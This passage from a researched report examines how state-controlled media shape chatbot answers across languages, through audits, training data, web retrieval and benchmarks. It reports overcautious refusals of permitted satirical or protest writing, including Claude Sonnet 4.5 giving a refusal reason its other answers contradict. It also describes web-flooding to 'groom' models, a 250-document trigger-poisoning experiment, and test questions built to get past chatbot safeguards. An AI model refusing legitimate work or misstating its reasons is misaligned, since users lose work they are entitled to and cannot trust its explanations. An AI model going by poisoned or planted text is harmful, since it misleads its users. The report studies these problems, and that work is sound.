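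To cover more models, the researchers wrote 828 questions about six countries and had AI models judge the answers. GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models, and Claude 3 Opus judged Anthropic's. On questions about China, the judges chose the Chinese-language answer 72.6 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.8 per cent for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. For both companies, the more capable model showed the larger gap. This may be because larger models tend to retain more of their training text, but two pairs of models are too few to establish a rule.

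Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English, while answers about the United States and Britain showed no clear pattern. Chinese state media often defend friendly governments, so this fits the idea that state text is responsible. The raters' choices about other countries were split nearly evenly only on average, because most raters chose the Chinese answer on some questions and the English one on others.

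### Questions from real users

Few people ask a chatbot whether a legislature is a rubber stamp, so Waight and colleagues also studied real conversations. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT's models in return for sharing their chats. They estimate that about 1.7 per cent of the Chinese-language conversations are about Chinese politics.

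In a sample of 98 such conversations, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. Only 29 were looking for information or an opinion. A slant in the model's answers can therefore end up in an essay whose readers don't know a chatbot wrote it.

The researchers then gave four commercial models 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, in the original Chinese and in English translation. The AI judge again tended to choose the Chinese answers for every model. One referee objected that people who volunteer their chats may be unusual, so the researchers added 130 questions from Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu, two Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got the same result. However, people on those sites were writing for other people and may phrase questions to a chatbot differently.

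### Thirty-seven countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, other countries with controlled media should show it too. Waight and colleagues tested this in early 2025 with 37 countries. They chose only countries home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so that text in the language was more likely to come from that country. The test would not work for English or Spanish, for example, because they are official languages in too many countries.

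The measure of press freedom was the index of Reporters Without Borders, averaged over 2022 and 2023. The countries are spread unevenly across its five categories:

| Press freedom | Score out of 100 | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 85 or more | 6 | Norway, Estonia |
| Satisfactory | 70 to 85 | 5 | Italy, South Africa |
| Problematic | 55 to 70 | 16 | Japan, Brazil, Ukraine |
| Difficult | 40 to 55 | 4 | Indonesia, Kazakhstan |
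| Very serious | Below 40 | 6 | India, Turkey, Turkmenistan |

The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 for each country, in both the national language and English. The questions were about the country, its institutions and its leaders. The less free a country's press, the more often the judge found the answer in the national language more favourable than the one in English. In the freest countries, the two Claude models showed little difference between the languages, and the GPT models were sometimes less favourable in the national language.

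The pattern was clear for questions about countries and institutions but much weaker for questions about leaders, especially with the Claude models. Waight and colleagues attribute this to Claude's tendency to avoid judging individual politicians. Post-training can apparently hide a difference between languages on one kind of question but not on another.

Some of the 37 languages represent their countries better than others. The language used for South Africa is Afrikaans, which only a minority of South Africans speak as a first language, so most of the country's journalism is in other languages. In India and Pakistan, much political writing is in English.

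### Do newer models show the same pattern?

*Nature* took almost a year and a half to review the paper, and by May 2026 the companies had largely retired the models it covered. The researchers therefore repeated their audits with newer ones. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, their article for general readers in Good Authority, reports GPT-5.5's results for 38 countries. As with the older models, the less open a country's media, the more often GPT-5.5's answers in the national language favoured those in power.

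The project's web page *Cross-National Audit* covers nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A panel of six AI judges from five companies scored most of the answers, which reduces the influence of any one judge. Only one judge scored the answers from DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, so their results are less certain.

The new audit also leaves out any question that a model refused in either language. The original study sent refusals to the judge like any other answer, so a refusal in English and a mild reply in Thai could count as a difference in favourability. The exclusions removed 33.6 per cent of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5. DeepSeek probably refused the most sensitive questions, so its remaining results aren't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's. The software looks for refusals phrased in English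 or Chinese and may miss some in other languages.

### Other explanations for the gap

Norwegian and Estonian don't show the same gap as Turkish, so a general tendency to write more warmly about one's own country can't be the whole explanation. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets encourages negative coverage, which may explain why chatbots describe some free countries less favourably in those countries' own languages. People in less free countries may also sincerely think better of their governments than people elsewhere do, while others may keep their criticism to themselves. Such self-censorship is an effect of state power, but it could contribute to the gap even without state-controlled text in the training data.

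The researchers also tested a question on which opinion and patriotic feeling hardly matter. They asked three models at what age, in months, a child should receive a given vaccine dose, using 56 languages and the official schedules of 59 countries. In countries whose schedule differs from the American one, the models gave the official local age more often when most of the language's speakers lived in that country. This supports the idea that official text in a language affects answers in that language, but the test didn't measure the effect of propaganda.

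English-language material also had a strong influence. When a country's official age for a dose differed from the American one, Claude 3 Opus still gave the American age 50.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 68.8 per cent of the time.

Translation could also create a false difference, for example by making criticism sound milder. The judges therefore saw every pair of answers twice, once with both in English and once with both in the other language. Suppose a Chinese answer and an English answer are equally favourable, but translation raises an answer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. The Chinese answer would win 60 per cent of the time when both appear in English, because it is the translated one. It would win 40 per cent of the time when both appear in Chinese, because the English answer is then the translated one. Its average would still be 50 per cent.

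In the 37-country audit, the GPT results were nearly the same whichever language the judge read. The Claude results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the national language, but the differences between free and unfree countries remained. Translation may therefore have exaggerated the Claude results a little. The wording of the questions is a less likely cause, because the researchers used the same templates for every country.

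The AI judges may have biases of their own. Three research assistants labelled a sample of the Chinese and English answers by hand, and the researchers used the majority labels to correct for the judges' errors. This barely changed the estimates. In the larger audit, using GPT-4o instead of Claude 3 Opus to judge Claude's answers also made little difference. But the hand-labelled sample doesn't cover languages such as Tajik and Turkmen, and adding more judges won't help if they all misread Tajik answers, or their English translations, in the same way.

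Poor language skills could produce a similar result, since a model that writes poor Turkmen may give short, bland answers with little criticism. But bland answers should make other governments look better too, and the researchers found no general link between a country's press freedom and how its language affected answers about the United States. Answers in the national languages of countries with less press freedom did lean somewhat towards China. Poor language skills also can't easily explain the results in Turkish or Vietnamese, which have plenty of text online.

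The audit also can't show which of two answers is slanted, because it measures only the difference between them. English-language news about Turkmenistan is mostly critical, so a neutral answer in Turkmen would look favourable beside an English answer that reflected that news. When the researchers repeated 30 per cent of the questions with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, the pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese. Chinese is a particularly useful comparison because Chinese state media often defend authoritarian governments, which should shrink the gap. But no language offers a neutral standard, and a more favourable answer isn't necessarily less accurate.

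Post-training is harder to rule out. Because most of it is in English, it may teach a model to describe an autocracy plainly in English without fully changing its answers in Kazakh. That could make the gap grow as press freedom falls, even without any state text in the training data. The comparison with Chinese makes this less likely but doesn't exclude it. Bladon and Bent's results offer some independent evidence against it, since their small models already leaned slightly more towards China in Chinese before post-training.

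Finally, press freedom is correlated with many other things, including wealth, region and the amount of text in a language. Although the audit used thousands of questions, a comparison of countries has only 37 cases, ten of them in the two lowest categories. Four of those ten are neighbouring former Soviet republics in Central Asia, so they are hardly independent examples. At a referee's suggestion, the researchers tried five other measures of media freedom and censorship from V-Dem, a research project on democracy. The results were similar, except that a government's technical capacity to censor was a weaker predictor. Haiti, for example, has little such capacity, but its press isn't very free either. Waight and colleagues describe this part of their work as correlational, and the added measures don't change that.

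### From state text to a chatbot's answer

The argument that state media influence commercial chatbots depends on several steps, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

| Step | Main evidence | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpora contain Chinese state wording | Matching passages in CulturaX | Shown for an open corpus |
| Commercial models trained on that wording | Models complete party phrases | Well supported, but the websites it came from are unknown |
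| State text can make answers more favourable | Extra training of Llama models | Shown in small open-weight models |
| Commercial models favour China more in Chinese | Human raters and AI judges | Shown |
| The gap grows as press freedom falls | Audit of 37 countries | Shown as a correlation |
| State text causes the gap in commercial models | The other five steps together | Inferred |

The inference has less support outside China. Waight and colleagues didn't search for state wording in Turkish or Vietnamese training text, or test whether models had memorised it. The inference is especially hard to support for Turkmen because Li and colleagues' counts imply that at least half of its state media pages come from other countries' outlets. If Turkmenistan's government affects what models write in Turkmen, it may do so more by preventing independent publishing in the country than by publishing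 its own text.

One referee thought the result unsurprising because models are known to reflect their training data, and cited three earlier studies with similar findings. The researchers replied that a difference between languages isn't inevitable, because a model uses many of the same parameters for all its languages and post-training affects every language. The referee also objected that the Llama experiment didn't resemble commercial training, and the researchers agreed that it was only suggestive.

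The reply is convincing on the first point. It was reasonable to expect some influence, but nobody could have predicted from theory that it would survive commercial post-training. The earlier studies make the difference between languages more credible because other researchers found it using different questions. The objection to the Llama experiment still stands.

### A test on Taiwan's status

Training data explain the results for Chinese developers' models less well. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, didn't evade the question and contained none of a list of phrases associated with Beijing's position. These are some of the scores out of ten:

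| Model | Developer | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 9 | 9 |
| DeepSeek Chat | DeepSeek | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Alibaba | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | Alibaba | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek did better in Chinese, and two other Chinese models did better by one question each. If state text in Chinese were the only influence, DeepSeek should have done worse. Ko concludes that the models' developers intentionally optimised them to spread Beijing's narrative to English speakers.

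There is too little data to support that conclusion. At best, DeepSeek's result depends on four questions that it passed in Chinese and failed in English. If chance alone decided which version failed, all four failures would be in the same language one time in eight. Ko also used traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, so the Chinese questions may have led the models to draw more on Taiwanese writing.

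That could explain DeepSeek's five passes in Chinese, but not why it passed only one question in English. Western models passed nine or ten of the English questions in the table, and DeepSeek presumably also trained on a lot of English web text. A more likely cause is its developer's post-training or a filter on its answers. Ko cites research which found that DeepSeek's R1 model avoids politically sensitive subjects in several languages, as do smaller models trained on its output. Waight and colleagues found R1 more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of questions, whether they asked in English or Chinese. For DeepSeek's models, the developer seems to matter more than the language of the question.

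The benchmark also measures agreement with Taiwan's position rather than balance. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, did most of the scoring himself. An answer fails automatically if it contains a phrase such as "One China principle", even if the model is only quoting Beijing's position to explain the dispute.

Ko also reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but this seems to be the number that missed a perfect score. Two of those 15, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 Max, gave the same result in both languages on every question, so at most 13 models gave different results in the two languages.

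### Refusing to criticise a government

A chatbot can also protect a government by declining to criticise it. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, tested this in March 2026 for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent all the requests in English from an internet address in Australia.

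The models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about the permissive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
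| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the Board's "Claude Sonnet 4") wrote a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles every time it was asked. It refused every request for one against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. It sometimes gave the reason that it doesn't produce such material about any political leader, which its other answers contradict. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

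The Board lists training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes but does not choose among them. Its figures make training data an unlikely main cause. Google's two models probably learned from similar web text, yet Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 per cent of requests about restrictive places and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Differences in post-training could easily explain this gap.

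The results for Taiwan also suggest that the models weren't simply following local law. Criticising the government is legal there, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. A general caution about tense political situations would explain this better. (Several other rows in the Board's table of Taiwan results seem to carry the wrong model's name, since they contradict the rates in its text.)

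The test covers only ten places, so the effect of speech laws is hard to separate from other differences. For instance, protesters face more danger in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, and most models refused flyers more often than limericks. The test also can't show whether asking in Thai would change the answer.

A model can refuse to write a flyer without taking the government's side. When the Board asked directly for opinions, the models refused 41 per cent of the time for both permissive and restrictive places. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the governments of the permissive places. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against a restrictive government, but they usually cited the danger to the protester rather than the government's merits.

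## Does state media reach users through web search as well?

A chatbot that searches the web can pass on state media even if its developer kept all of it out of the training data. In English, the leading chatbots reject most of the false claims that Russia, China and Iran spread abroad, but do somewhat worse in Mandarin. Recent tests show much less about how chatbots answer questions about a government's own record in a small language in which that government publishes much of the news.

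### How a web page gets into an answer

When a user asks about recent events, a chatbot's software usually runs a web search and adds passages from some of the results to the model's input. The model then predicts an answer from the question and the passages. The passages shift its predictions without changing its parameters, much as official terms in a question make an official-sounding answer more likely.

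A model also reads far fewer pages in a search than in training. Suppose state outlets supply 80 per cent of the pages on a subject and a search picks five at random. About a third of the time, all five will come from state outlets. Real search engines rank pages by relevance and quality, so the actual chance may be higher or lower. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, points out that search engines can use only the pages they can open, which favours state outlets without paywalls.

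Retrieval is easier to correct than training, because a developer can block a website and keep its pages out of the next answer. According to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), the only remedy for text that a model has already learned is a full and expensive retraining.

### An experiment with disputed territories

Li and colleagues tested retrieval with their 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. For each question, their software searched WorldStateMedia for the articles with the most similar embeddings, gave them to a model, and asked it which country the territory belongs to. The researchers varied which articles the software could search. For a question about Crimea in Russian, the four versions were as follows:

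| Outlets searched | Articles in English | Articles in national languages |
|---|---|---|
| One country's | Russian outlets' English articles | Russian outlets' Russian articles |
| All claimants' | English articles from Russian and Ukrainian outlets | Russian and Ukrainian articles from both countries' outlets |

Searching only one country's outlets simulates conditions in a language where a single government supplies most of the news. The English articles represent media aimed at foreigners, and the articles in national languages represent media aimed at citizens.

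The researchers used three measures. Factual agreement is how often the model's answer in English matches Wikipedia. Consistency is how often its answers to the same question agree across languages. If a model names country A in English and in A's language, but country B in B's language, only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Tilt is the relative difference between how often answers match Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls a territory and how often they match in the other claimants' languages. If those rates were 80 and 40 per cent, the tilt would be 100 per cent.

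The test covered 16 combinations of four models and four kinds of search. Compared with no retrieval, retrieving state media lowered factual agreement in eight combinations, made little difference in six and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight combinations, but that comparison is less useful because the test used Wikipedia as the answer key.

The tilt was largest when the model was given one country's English-language articles. For two of the models, it exceeded 100 per cent, so answers in the controlling country's language matched Wikipedia more than twice as often as the other answers did. Li and colleagues offer two explanations, which their experiment can't distinguish between. The articles written for foreigners may be more one-sided, or a view may influence models' answers more when it is presented in English.

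Giving the models articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent and less tilted, with both kinds of article, but it also produced the lowest factual agreement. Both can happen because a model that names the same wrong country in every language is perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues suggest that the competing arguments led models away from Wikipedia's answer.

A pool of everyone's media can also be very uneven. The researchers compared 215,984 English articles from state-controlled Russian outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, at least 95 per cent of the statements came from the Russian side. A search that returns only the closest matches from such a pool could include hardly any Ukrainian articles, so a developer who wants both sides would have to reserve some of the results for each.

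The experiment shows what can happen more than what typically does. It tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B), and Li and colleagues leave newer models to later work. The models were given only state media, whereas a real search would usually return other sources too. Because the search covered independent broadcasters such as the BBC as well as controlled outlets, the results also don't isolate the effect of state control.

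### Websites written for machines

State outlets publish mainly for people, but some propagandists also try to reach chatbots. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model, reports that it includes more than 190 websites.

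The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project (2025), a group that studies disinformation, argued that the network seemed designed to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content, a tactic now called "LLM grooming". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, as telling Russian officials in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

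In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33.55 per cent of their answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in 18.22 per cent, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*. NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, and it designed some of them to get around the chatbots' safeguards. The result therefore shows that chatbots could repeat these claims, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users saw them.

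DFRLab found 37 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network makes its pages easy to collect by publishing a machine-readable list of them. DFRLab tested for memorised text using Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network wrote most of its articles. The test therefore can't show whether newer models have learned them.

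The same model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article in which the Russian channel RT promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved the article at least 17 times that year. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation called Doppelgänger, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Many pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text with a script that the crawler doesn't run, so Common Crawl saved them as empty pages. But the network's sites also carry paid press releases that the crawler can read, and the model reproduced one almost word for word. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had issued it to promote a documentary about the Iraq War.

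DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda articles to skew future models, and cites an experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model with 13 billion parameters. That experiment trained models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Since ordinary text didn't contain the phrase, the planted documents were the only examples of what should follow it. Articles about the war in Ukraine, by contrast, compete with a huge amount of other reporting in English. The Pravda articles would be more likely to change a model's answers on a subject that few others write about, or in a language with little text.

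### Later tests are more reassuring

The largest test so far found much less repetition than NewsGuard's first report did. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) summarises the test, which they reported in the journal PNAS. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. Software wrote some of the questions from known Kremlin propaganda and others from news reports about Ukraine.

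Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers to questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda agreed with its narratives, and the rate was lower still for questions based on news. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of an event, they questioned it more than half the time. They sometimes cited the Pravda network, but cited reliable news sources far more often. No model was best on every measure. Gemini cited no Kremlin websites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with it.

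In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, explaining poorly how they chose them, and not allowing for variation in a model's answers. Their own test is better on all these points. Improvements in the chatbots may still explain some of the difference from 2025.

Chatbots also did fairly well in a smaller test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. For each story, the testers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

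The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the beginning, analysed it correctly and reached the right conclusion. For example, NPR didn't count a Meta AI answer that treated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers in France as real and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

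The chatbots were also less likely to fail completely than ordinary search engines, even though a search engine passed if a single relevant link on its first page avoided repeating the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links.

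Chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned websites about as often as the search engines listed them, so their better results don't come from avoiding such sites. They can read a page and reject its claims. ChatGPT, for instance, noted that the figures for a supposed petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media. But state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded.

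Counting citations is different from counting false answers, because a chatbot can cite a page and reject its claim, although the link may still send readers to the outlet. In July 2026, Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported researchers' findings that chatbots still draw on such material. This is consistent with Greene and Shapiro's results, which also included some citations of Kremlin-linked sites.

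### How models do without a search

A model can more easily reject a misleading page if it already knows the subject. In June 2026, the Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, released a benchmark that measures this knowledge by testing models without web access. According to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*, the benchmark put 75 questions about 14 Russian narratives to 60 models in English, Estonian and Russian. Some questions were neutral, some contained a false assumption, and some were written to manipulate the model into repeating propaganda.

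The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 95.2 out of 100. Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) gives scores of 88.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, about the same as Anthropic's models from nearly two years earlier. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse in Russian than in English, as did the Chinese open-weight models Kimi K2 and Step 3.5 Flash.

Another Claude model scored the answers, which may have helped Anthropic's models. But experts from Propastop, an Estonian volunteer group that tracks Russian propaganda, had checked its judgement, and models from Nvidia and Alibaba also came near the top. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 Max passed none of Ko's questions about Taiwan, so resistance to one government's claims may not extend to another's.

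The benchmark reflects an Estonian view of which narratives are propaganda. It is one of six tests on the Institute of the Estonian Language's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, a public leaderboard for models' abilities in Estonian. It shows that a small country can check foreign models against its own concerns, but it does not show how models describe Estonia's own government. Estonian is also not typical of small languages, because Estonia has a free press and all the state media pages in its language come from independent broadcasters.

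### False claims, tone and language

The reassuring results mostly concern false claims about international events, and only some of the tests compared languages:

| Test | Languages | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | English and claimants' languages | Territorial disputes | State media often lowered factual agreement |
| Greene and Shapiro | Not given in their summary | The war in Ukraine | Under 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives |
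| NPR and NewsGuard | English | Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods | About three quarters debunked |
| Estonian benchmark | English, Estonian, Russian | Russian narratives | Top models scored about 95 out of 100, some did worse in Russian |

A model that answers well in English may not do so even in another widely spoken language. When Greene, Shapiro and their partners tested answers to questions about voting in the 2026 American elections, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

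Lin and Blachez (2026) found a similar difference in their NewsGuard study, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. They asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that favour China. Asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24 per cent of the time in English and 33 per cent in Mandarin. Each figure is based on 220 answers, so the gap is about 20 answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. At least two of the listed models, Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, were more than a year old.

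The chatbots also cited Chinese-language pages of the Russian state outlet Sputnik nine times in Mandarin, but never cited Sputnik in English. Asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence. In Mandarin it answered yes and cited Xinhua, although Mistral says its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones. Lin and Blachez attribute the overall gap to such sources, but their test can't rule out differences in what the models learned in training.

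The subject made a larger difference than the language. The chatbots repeated 35 per cent of the claims about Taiwan and 20 per cent of those about the West. Even in English, they repeated 33 per cent of the Taiwan claims. Lin and Blachez think this is probably because few international outlets cover local news in Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media as the main source. Research cited by NPR also found more inaccurate answers where reliable sources are scarce and doubtful ones are plentiful.

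This helps explain why NPR's stories may have been relatively easy for chatbots. Journalists and fact-checkers around the world follow the war in Ukraine, so a chatbot that searches for a claim about it has a good chance of finding a correction, while a false claim about a provincial governor in Turkmenistan may never be corrected.

An answer can also favour a government without containing a false claim. Lin and Blachez found stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", in 18 per cent of the Mandarin answers and 7 per cent of the English ones. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined how models write about the war in Ukraine, including their emotional language and choice of place names. Models that looked neutral in standard accuracy tests still had stable leanings. Waight and colleagues' audits measured how favourable answers were, so low rates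 of repeated falsehoods don't contradict their results. A chatbot could reject every story in NPR's test and still describe Kazakhstan's government more warmly in Kazakh than in English.

Web search might reduce that difference, because a chatbot can look for sources in languages that the user doesn't read. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR about cases in which the only refutation of a conspiracy theory was in Turkish and a chatbot found and summarised it. But Li and colleagues cite studies in which multilingual retrieval systems favoured documents in the language of the question or in languages with a lot of text. If a user asks about Xinjiang in Uyghur, a preference for Uyghur documents could lead the chatbot to the region's official press, while a preference for languages with more text could lead it to independent reporting in English or to Chinese state media.

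## Whose values does a model express when state text is left out?

Deleting state-controlled text from a training corpus gives every other source a larger share. In a small language, those sources may include Bible translations, foreign broadcasters and pages machine-translated from English. The views a model expresses also come partly from text in other languages and from post-training, which deleting state text does not change.

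### How deletion changes the proportions

Suppose that 100 pages in a language discuss the country's parliament. These invented figures show what happens when a developer deletes the pages from state-controlled outlets:

| Source | Pages | Share after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| State-controlled outlets | 60 | 0 |
| Foreign broadcasters | 25 | 62.5 |
| Exile media | 10 | 25 |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 12.5 |

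The foreign broadcasters have published nothing new, but the model now learns most of what it writes about the parliament from them. It also has only 40 pages on the subject, so one careless article affects what it writes more than before.

The change is smaller across a whole corpus. State media pages make up 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur total, so deleting them all would raise each remaining source's share by about a fifth.

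Deleting text in one language also makes text in other languages more important. Suppose the language's own text and the text in other languages count equally in Longpre and colleagues' scaling law. If a developer deletes a fifth of the language's own text, the other languages' share of the total rises from 50 to 56 per cent. The law predicts a model's error, not its opinions, so this is only a rough guide to whose views the model will pick up.

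### Foreign broadcasters and exile media

Public broadcasters from abroad are the easiest of these sources to count. The table combines Li and colleagues' figures for four languages with those for countries where many of the speakers live:

| Language | State media pages | From independent outlets (%) | Non-English pages from home governments' outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 57,000 | 92.5 | 2,531 (Tanzania, Kenya and Uganda) |
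| Hausa | 40,000 | 97.4 | 323 (Nigeria) |
| Pashto | 38,000 | 68.8 | 18,300 (Afghanistan) |
| Amharic | 28,000 | 56.3 | 17,000 (Ethiopia) |

The independent pages in the other languages, like those in Hausa, must come from abroad, because the home governments' outlets are all controlled. The BBC, Germany's DW and Radio France Internationale all have Hausa and Swahili services. Deleting only the controlled outlets would remove about 0.2 per cent of Hausa pages and 2.8 per cent of Amharic pages. Nearly all the remaining state media text would then come from foreign public broadcasters. A filter based on the 2025 labels would also delete any Voice of America pages in these languages.

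Governments don't dictate what independent broadcasters cover, but editors in London or Bonn still decide which Nigerian stories matter. Those governments also fund the broadcasters partly to gain influence abroad. It is unclear how such text affects a model's answers in Hausa, because Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment didn't separate independent outlets from state-controlled ones.

Li and colleagues' list covers only state media, so their counts leave out privately owned exile newsrooms. Exile journalists can report what censors at home would delete. But many left because they opposed the government or were persecuted by it, so their opinions aren't representative of the country's. They also have to rely on sources they can't easily visit. A model trained mainly on exiles' writing about a government would probably describe its abuses more fully than one trained on the official press,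 but would be less able to explain why some citizens support it.

### Scripture, small Wikipedias and machine translation

Religious organisations translate into languages that few publishers serve. Complete Bibles exist in more than 700 languages, and each has roughly 750,000 words, or 1.5 million tokens at two tokens per word. In the smallest group of languages that Chen and Jumelet tested, each language has at most 10 million tokens in Common Crawl, so a single Bible would be at least 15 per cent of the text.

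Scripture contains nothing about a modern parliament, so it can't directly replace state news on that subject. It is more likely to affect what a model writes about marriage, obedience or punishment, and it may make the model's style archaic. Waight and colleagues name religious denominations among the institutions that could influence models the way states do, but they didn't test the effect of religious text.

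Developers often turn next to Wikipedia, but some small editions depend on very few people. In 2020 readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles for Scots Wikipedia, mostly in English with altered spelling. A model trained on them would learn a language that nobody speaks. In the edition for Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, one man used software to generate most of the roughly six million articles. FineWeb-2 has only 205,000 Cebuano pages across all websites, so most of those articles either never reached the corpus or were filtered out.

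A few editors can also give an edition a political slant. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, published an assessment of the Croatian edition. It found that a group of nationalist administrators had controlled the edition for about a decade and distorted its account of Croatia's fascist regime in the Second World War. Croatia's government hadn't ordered this, and a filter that removes state media would have kept every page.

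Machine-translated pages are harder to recognise. Researchers at Amazon reported in 2024 that such pages make up a large share of the web text in lower-resource languages. Much of it seemed to be low-quality English content translated into many languages at once. These pages are labelled as text in another language, but they bring English-language subjects and assumptions into the corpus, along with translation errors.

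### Borrowing from English

English would influence a model's answers even if no one translated any text. Waight and colleagues cite research finding that models trained mostly on English use it as an internal pivot, processing questions in other languages partly through English. This may help explain why the models in their vaccine test so often gave the American age for a dose.

Opinions that a model picks up from its training text are harder to spot than factual errors such as a wrong vaccine age. Researchers usually look for them by giving models the same questionnaires that social scientists give to people. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that answers from five popular models were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The questions were in English, so the study didn't show whether the models would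 express different values in another language.

### Does the language of the question change a model's values?

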